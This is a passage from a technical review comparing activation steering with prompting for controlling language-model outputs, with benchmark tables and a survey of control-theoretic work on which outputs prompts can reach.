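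Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the activations average (2, 5) for the formal texts and (1, 1) for the informal ones, then $z$ is (1, 4). With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (3, 0) becomes (3.5, 2).

The subtraction should cancel everything the two sets have in common. But if the formal texts are mostly contracts and the informal ones mostly chats, the vector will reflect legal content as well as formality. One remedy is to use the same questions in both sets and add an instruction to one set, as Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *RealControlBench*. A vector made this way depends on an instruction the model already understands, so it can't bring out an attribute that no prompt can. Researchers can also start from existing texts, as Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) did in *Right Token, Right Time* with collections of toxic, fearful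 and sad writing.

The strength of an intervention can be adjusted continuously, but the same value doesn't always have the same effect. Xu and colleagues searched for the best strength for each of their target concepts, and on Gemma 2 9B the best values for mean-difference vectors ranged from 1 to 8. Raising the strength usually made the concept more evident in the answers, but past some point they became less fluent and less relevant.

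Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so all the comparisons below use open models, none with more than 32 billion weights. Only the companies that own the leading commercial models can run the same tests on them.

### From a general tone to a particular word

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the usual reference for the claim that prompting beats steering. It covers hundreds of concepts taken from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into many individual features. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list these scores for two sets of 500 concepts:

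| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Vector trained on example answers (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |

Prompting won easily, although even its better score was only a little over half the maximum.

The type of concept may explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues point out that features from sparse autoencoders are often very narrow, and their benchmark, SteerEval, sorts requests into three levels from broad to narrow. The first level sets a general aim, such as more enthusiasm. The second specifies how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the third requires particular wording, such as the word "hooray". SteerEval has eight concepts at each level in each of three domains: language features, sentiment and personality.

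GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers on the same three qualities that AxBench uses, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings, averaged over the three domains and three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

| Method | General aim | Way of expressing it | Particular wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
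| Prompt, three pairs of examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For general aims, steering and zero-shot prompting did about equally well overall. The trained vector scored higher on expressing the concept, averaging 2.97 against 2.57 for the prompt, but the other two ratings offset this advantage. When the target was a general language feature, for instance, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.98 for relevance with the prompt and 3.12 with the trained vector. A user who cares more about a strong tone than an exact answer might prefer steering for such aims.

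When the task was to produce particular wording, the mean-difference vector barely improved on no control. The search for the best strength usually returned 1, the lowest value in the published settings, presumably because no setting worked. The poor result is unsurprising because the steered model received only the question, so the vector had to convey the whole request, while the prompt could contain the word "hooray". A vector that averages over many answers is better suited to producing a general tendency than to placing one word at one point in the text.

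Adding examples to the prompts raised the score over all levels from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen, but only from 3.10 to 3.12 on Gemma. In the comparisons by Ashok and Póczos and by Lorandi and Belz, examples often made control worse. Those in SteerEval may have worked better because each paired an answer that expressed the concept with a nearly identical one that did not, which shows the model what to imitate. Adding more pairs, up to 16, brought little further gain at the two broader levels and sometimes worsened control of particular wording.

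### When the steered model never sees the instruction

RealControlBench has the most one-sided results. Cai and colleagues tested five requirements: writing in lowercase, using only one sentence, avoiding commas, ending with a question and ending with the exact words "Hope this helps!" To make each vector, they compared activations on 100 questions with and without the instruction. They then steered the model on 200 new questions without giving it the instruction. An answer counted as a success only if a program confirmed that it met the requirement and a judge model rated it coherent and adequate. The table gives the average percentage of successes.

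| Model | No control | Instruction in the prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 90.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5 | 89.9 | 34.0 |

The researchers chose the steering layer and strength for each requirement using the same 200 questions they used for the final score, which favoured steering. Steering still lost by more than 55 points on every model. However, the requirements are all narrow ones that a program can check, and steering also did worst in SteerEval on the narrowest requests, those for particular wording.

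No steering method produced the exact ending "Hope this helps!", even though the models' activations clearly showed when the prompt asked for it. In 650 of Qwen3 8B's 1,152 attention heads, a simple classifier could tell without error whether the prompt had asked for this ending. One steering method shifted the output of 48 of the most accurate heads, but the ending still never appeared, so being able to detect an instruction in a model's activations does not mean that changing those activations will make the model follow it.

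Steering was also worse than prompting at shortening the models' reasoning on mathematics problems. An instruction to be brief made Qwen3 8B's reasoning 41.5% shorter and lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%. No vector shortened it by more than 3.2%. On Llama, the strongest vector shortened the reasoning by 22.8% and the prompt by 29.6%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8% with the vector and only to 47.2% with the prompt.

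Another test concerned decisions about using software tools. The model had to ask for a missing detail, or explain that it had no suitable tool, and then make the right call once the user supplied what was missing. Prompting completed both steps more often than steering, succeeding 24.5% of the time on Qwen, 20.8% on Llama and 45.3% on Gemma, compared with 18.3%, 4.0% and 26.5% for the best steering methods. In longer conversations, steering did slightly better on all three models, but both methods had low success rates. Out of 600 conversations, the best vector succeeded in 63 on Qwen and 7 on Gemma, while the prompt succeeded in 57 and 6.

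### Fear, sadness and toxicity in base models

Eshraghi and colleagues report a clearer advantage for steering. They had base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B continue texts, aiming for less toxic continuations of toxic openings and fearful or sad continuations of neutral ones. Classifiers scored the results. The two new steering methods changed the scores more than prompting did on every task, except when they could steer only a very small share of the tokens.

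The samples show how the prompts failed. When prompted to continue "Nothing but net. He got a" in a sad way, the model wrote about a boy with a perfect score on a math test and proud parents. Another continuation contained a swear word even though the prompt explicitly banned profanity.

The researchers tried many wordings and kept those that worked best on separate texts. But they wrote the prompts as orders to an assistant, and the prompt against toxicity contained a numbered list of strict rules. Base models often respond poorly to them. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, asking the original GPT-3 to be respectful had no visible effect on toxicity either. A prompt that introduced the text as a sad story might have worked better. Eshraghi and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to instruction-tuned models.

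The classifiers may also have overrated the steered text. One model steered toward fear continued "Let's be friends!!" by writing that it was "not a big fan of the word 'fear,'" and went on to discuss leaving its comfort zone. The prompted model wrote "I'm scared!", which is short but expresses fear more directly.

More generally, steering every token does unnecessary harm to the text. When Gemma was steered away from toxicity at every token, perplexity on ordinary requests rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and a judge model rated the steered answer better than the unsteered one only 43% of the time. The new methods check how far the current activation already lies in the desired direction and intervene mainly where it falls short. When they steered half the tokens, perplexity stayed below 25 and the judge rated the steered answers better 56–57% of the time. In a separate test that also steered half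 the tokens, the better of the two methods lowered the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.12 for tokens chosen at random.

### What a prompt does to each token

Heyman and Vandeputte asked whether prompts also act unevenly. They treat a prompt as a kind of activation steering that the model performs on itself, and measure it directly. First they have the model write a reply with an instruction in the prompt. Then they feed the same reply through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. For each token $i$ of the reply, they subtract one activation from the other:

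$$\Delta_i = h_i(\text{with instruction}) - h_i(\text{without instruction})$$

Because the reply is identical in both runs, any difference comes from the instruction. When Llama 3.2 3B was asked to flatter the user, the difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. It was largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have become more or less flattering. This makes sense because a request for flattery matters a great deal at the start of a sentence and hardly at all halfway through the name "New York". A standard steering vector makes the same addition in both places.

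They then built a method that imitates the prompt. It replaces each activation with

$$h_i + \alpha\, \lambda(h_i)\, z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)$$

so the activation itself determines how strongly to steer at that token. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered activations are as close as possible to the ones the prompt produced. The researchers kept only the replies in which the prompt had worked, which gives the imitation a chance to become more reliable than the original.

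One test compared how strongly steering and prompting produced three undesirable traits: evil, flattery and making things up. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with the steering strength set so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
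| Imitation of the prompt, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation of the prompt, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The version that steers every layer did as well as prompting on the two Llama models and better on Qwen. It also scored higher than prompting on AxBench, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant.

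Much of the improvement over ordinary vectors came from steering more layers and learning directly from a prompt's effects, rather than from varying the strength across tokens. A fixed vector in every layer, trained on the same objective, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6 on the three models in the traits test, about as well as the version with varying strength. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can shift the fixed vector's effect towards the tokens where it is needed.

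Formatting was harder to imitate. A program checked answers to twelve types of formatting instruction from IFEval, and the table gives the percentage that followed the instruction. The steering method here works in one layer and is trained to make the prompted replies more probable instead of copying the activations.

| Model | Instruction only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 |
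| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 |

Five of the twelve types contain a detail that varies, such as how many sections the answer should have. One vector for "sections" can't specify the number, so steering alone was at a disadvantage. When the researchers left these types out, steering alone beat the instruction on two of the four models.

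The last column is the most useful for anyone who can edit activations. Adding steering to the instruction raised success by 7 to 24 points over the instruction alone, but made replies somewhat less coherent on three of the four models. The prompt could supply the details while the vector added emphasis. Attention biasing and classifier-free guidance also strengthen a written request, but by different means.

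The imitation also suggests how simple a prompt's effect is. For flattery, one direction per layer was enough to reproduce most of the effect. From the tenth layer on, the imitation's activations were closer to the original prompt's than were those produced by other wordings of the same request. But for several formatting instructions, training hardly reduced the error, so their effect must involve more than one direction. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) connect steering to the hidden-concept account of prompting, in which prompts and vectors both change how much weight a model gives a concept. This account fits a single trait such as flattery better than an instruction to write three sections.

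### Steering one token and then stopping

A prompt comes before the output and later tokens attend to it, so it doesn't have to be added again at each step. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether steering could work the same way. They begin with a single attention head, which computes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

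Here $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight before rescaling. Adding a prompt token $p$ puts another term in each sum. Changing the last existing token $n$ can have exactly the same effect, if its new weight and value are

$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v_n' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

Suppose the last token has a weight of 1 and the prompt token would have a weight of 3. After steering, the last token must have a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter its original value and three quarters the prompt token's value. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if some change to the token would alter its weight without altering its value.

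The match is exact only for some of the tokens that later attend to the steered one. If another token gives the prompt twice the weight of the original token instead of three times, the fixed mixture is slightly wrong. The researchers prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the cases that match exactly. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, it also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens, so one steered token is a poorer substitute for a long instruction than for a single word. The proof covers one attention step with everything else held fixed, so it does not show that a steered model and a prompted one would write the same text.

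Still, it suggested a practical method called prefix steering, which adds an ordinary mean-difference vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continues for a few more tokens, and then stops. The method was tested on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, with tasks that included refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment and being polite. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the control that came from steering the whole output, and lowered the models' scores on general knowledge or mathematics less.

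Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the request. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over refusals and over writing the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, which would make a box easy to prompt for and plain text harder. If they are right, steering is most useful where an instruction conflicts with what the model would normally do.

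The effect of steering a single token could last for two reasons. Later tokens may keep attending to the altered activation, as they would to a prompt, or the model may be continuing from the first words of its output. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse, which an unsteered model might also have done after that word. The second explanation fits the formatting results less well, because the final answer comes after a long stretch of reasoning that may contain no hint of its format. Zhu and Zhu did not distinguish between the two explanations. One test would be to give an unsteered model the opening words of a steered answer and see whether it finishes the same way.

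## Which outputs can a prompt reach at all?

When a prompt fails, a better prompt might have worked, or no prompt might be able to produce the desired output. Most experiments on control can't tell these cases apart, because they try only a few wordings. To separate them, some researchers have turned to control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. They treat the prompt as the input to a system and the generated text as its output. For a starting text $x_0$, such as a user's message, the reachable set is

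$$R(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some allowed prompt makes the model produce } y \text{ from } x_0\,\}$$

A model is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach every one of them from every starting text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research on this idea. Which outputs a prompt can reach depends heavily on which prompts are allowed and how precisely the output has to match the target.

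### Reaching any meaning

In an early attempt at this question, *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) noticed that almost every output is reachable, including gibberish, because a model that samples its tokens at random gives almost any sequence a tiny chance. For controllability they therefore require a probability close to 1. They also consider meanings instead of exact sentences, where a meaning is a group of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. "Thanks for your help" and "I appreciate your assistance" might belong to the same group.

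They conclude that a chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings, but only under strong assumptions. Every input and output must be "meaningful", which they define as something a person could assemble from pieces of text on the Internet. The model must be well trained, so that any sentence it generates with probability above a certain threshold is meaningful, and it must attend to every token in the user's message. Finally, they postulate that the model maps meanings one to one, so that each output meaning has exactly one input meaning.

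The claim of controllability depends mostly on the last assumption, because if every output meaning has an input that leads to it, then some prompt can reach it almost by definition. The assumption is doubtful as stated, since "Is Paris in France?" and "Is seven a prime number?" mean different things but both lead to "Yes". Controllability may need only the weaker assumption that each output meaning has at least one input that leads to it, but Soatto and colleagues give no experimental evidence for that either. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) adds that the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

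### Reaching a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful text and measured reachability in real models. They took short passages from Wikipedia, 8 to 32 tokens long, and chose a target token for each. They then checked whether a prompt of up to ten tokens, placed before the passage, could make the target the model's likeliest next token. If $R^k(x_0)$ is the set of targets that prompts of at most $k$ tokens can reach, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset when

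$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon$$

The models were Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. When the target was the token that came next in the article, a suitable prompt existed in over 97% of 5,000 cases, so $\epsilon$ was below 0.03 for $k = 10$. The 75 tokens that were already most likely under a model were reachable at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, only 46% were reachable for Falcon 7B. The true figures may all be higher, because failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

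Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A prompt can therefore reach a token even when its initial probability is low.

But this is weak evidence about ordinary control. A reply that begins with "The" can be formal or informal, so controlling its first token doesn't determine its tone. The prompts could also be any string of tokens, including ones no person would think to write, and each had to work for only one passage. Someone who wants formal replies needs a prompt in ordinary words that works for many messages.

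### Reaching a long text

There are far fewer short prompts than long outputs, which limits what short prompts can reach. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are $65{,}536^{10}$ possible prompts of ten tokens and $65{,}536^{100}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt gives one output, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in every $65{,}536^{90}$ of these outputs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for models that sample at random in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. Whatever the model, some long outputs remain very unlikely under every short prompt.

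This limit hardly matters when the goal is to control an attribute such as formality. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and a user who wants a formal email doesn't need one particular email. If we sort outputs into ten levels of formality, there are only ten targets and far more prompts than that.

Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method for it is known. They also show that when the output is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a fixed output. When the prompt is much longer than the output, the model tends to give the same answer to different queries if they have the same length and end in the same token. These two results about length hold only beyond a threshold that depends on the model and may be far greater than any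 length people use.

The first of these results is also consistent with a formal tone that lasts, because Yu and colleagues calculate each token's probability given the output before it. Near the end of a formal letter, the letter itself is strong evidence that the next sentence should be formal, so the prompt adds little further evidence.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Yu and colleagues explain that this only seems to conflict with the preceding results, because the proof uses a transformer constructed for the purpose. An ordinary user has to work with an existing model.

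Trained input vectors can reach many more outputs than words can. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single trained vector can make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens, or sequences of nearly 800 random tokens. Such a vector works like a very short learned prefix, but it cannot be typed as text.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. But different internal states can lead to the same text, so this doesn't show that steering can produce texts that prompts can't.

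### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies attributes directly, using requests that a person might write. For formality, the request is "Generate a story that is 40% formal", with the percentage drawn at random each time. A scoring model rates each output from 0 to 1, and the researchers divide this scale into ten bins. They send many requests after the same opening text and record which bins the outputs fall into. These bins, slightly widened, are the estimated reachable set for that opening. The researchers repeat this with other openings, and the bins reached from every opening form the estimated controllable set.

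The number of requests comes from a short calculation. Suppose the outputs fall into a certain bin with probability at least $p$. The chance that $m$ independent requests all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, we need

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and $m$ must also be at least $N$. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ set to 0.05, the answer is 104. After 104 requests, the researchers can be 95% confident that they have seen every bin that at least 5% of the outputs fall into.

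Cheng and colleagues include a bin in the controllable set if it is reachable in this sense from at least 90% of openings. Their settings require at least 57 openings, and more than 104 requests for each opening because the chances of error add up.

The guarantee doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it applies only to the chosen requests, openings and scorer. If a bin is missing, these requests seldom reach it, though another prompt might. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could reach the formality scores they requested, including 0 and 1.

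The study tested three small instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and used another model to write the openings. After each miss, the model received a fixed message with its score, the requested score and an instruction to try again, for up to five turns. With no examples, none of the models covered the full range of formality, and all three leaned towards formal text. When the first request included five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it showed how far off they were.

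Qwen partly managed this by adapting the examples. The example for 25% formality was "Wow I'm so tired." Asked for 25.65%, Qwen wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%, and then "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it first wrote instructions for composing a formal story, then kept telling the reader to proceed to "the designated location". Every request asked for a story, but none of these outputs is much of one. The test measures only the attribute, so it shows which formality scores a model can reach, but not whether it can reach them while doing the task.

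A model can also cover every bin without following the request. For example, it could cover the whole scale by writing formal text when asked for informal text, and informal text when asked for formal. When the researchers asked image generators for a given percentage of colour saturation, two generators covered the full range, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the average distance between the requested and actual scores. For Qwen3 4B with five examples and feedback, the median across openings was 0.09. In zero-shot tests of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, coverage improved with size, but even the largest model was off by about 0.25 on average. Random scores would be off by 0.33, and a model that ignored the request and always wrote text scoring 0.5 would be off by 0.25, about the same as the 14B model.

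Some of this error may come from the scorer, which rates being fed up with the rain as twice as formal as being tired of the weather, though it is hard to see why. A model that has never seen the scorer also can't predict which text would score 25.65%. A coarser request, such as "informal", would be a fairer test of what users normally want.

Results also varied between attributes. With five examples and feedback, Qwen3 4B could produce an odd or even number on request from every opening. But when asked for sentences with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, it covered only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma. The models did worst on long words, and the prompt's only example of these was wrong. It gave "Stop redistribution!" as averaging 10 letters per word, but the average is 9.

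### What users can get a model to produce

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments a program writes the requests, so they leave out the user's skill at finding a good prompt. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, put the user back in. Let $r(x)$ be how much a user values an output $x$, $S$ the set of outputs the model can produce, and $\hat{y}$ the output the user ends up with. The shortfall from the best possible output has two parts:

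$$\max_x r(x) - r(\hat{y}) = \underbrace{\max_x r(x) - \max_{x \in S} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S} r(x) - r(\hat{y})}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose the ideal email would be worth 10 to a user, the best one the model can write is worth 9, and the user gets one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4, so a more capable model would help this user less than a better way of controlling the current one.

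To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues chose targets that the model had already produced. They had each of five language models rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone. Users saw both the original headline and the rewrite, and had five attempts to make the same model produce the rewrite. They could not use words from the target, which stopped them from asking the model to repeat it. Sixty-two people worked on 118 targets, and other people rated the results.

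| Model | Raters "very satisfied" | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 42% |
| All five | 18% | 47% |

If the users' changes had made no difference, the last column would be about 50%, so five attempts brought no overall improvement. The average satisfaction score was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4.

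However, the task was harder than most real requests. A user could get the style exactly right and still lose points because the headline used different words. Users also couldn't use words from the target, so if it included "hilarious", they could not make the most natural request, for a hilarious headline. Random sampling may have added to the gap, since even the prompt that produced the target might give a different headline the next time. Rating some repeats of that prompt would show how much of the shortfall came from the users' wording. In Zhang and colleagues' study with sliders, people met most of the goals with ordinary prompts, but those goals were much coarser than a particular headline.

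Vafa and colleagues also ran a larger study in which users tried to reproduce 554 target images with ten image generators. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first 62% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite users' first prompts without seeing the target or any of the generated images. With the same number of attempts, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the users' improvement. Much of that improvement may therefore come from having several tries rather than from learning to prompt.

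### What it takes to reach a given formality

Suppose a user wants an email with a formality score between 0.5 and 0.6. Some prompt can almost certainly produce one, because the user could paste in an email with a score in that range and ask the model to copy it. This makes the range reachable in the weakest sense, but such a prompt is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the email.

An ordinary request may also reach the range, but perhaps not the one that names the desired score. If the model tends to write formally, asking for "30% formal" might produce text that scores 0.55, while asking for "55% formal" produces text that scores 0.9. The range would count as reachable under Cheng and colleagues' method, but a user would have to discover which number to ask for.

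Reliable control is harder still, because the same prompt has to work for many messages. Suppose one wording works for 60 of 100 messages and another works only for the remaining 40. The range is reachable from all 100 messages, so the model is controllable in the engineering sense. But a company that must choose one of these wordings for all its emails will succeed at most 60% of the time. Generating several drafts can help when a program can pick the best, as Chang and colleagues found with rewrites, but only if good drafts turn up often enough.

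A user can check reliability by testing the prompt on new messages. For a prompt written in advance, 185 messages are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to be 95% confident that the measured success rate is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Picking the best prompt after seeing the results takes more testing, because some prompts will do well by luck. If the user could choose from every possible ten-token prompt in Falcon's vocabulary, the bound that Yu and colleagues prove would require about 96,000 messages. Choosing among ten ordinary wordings requires only about 300.
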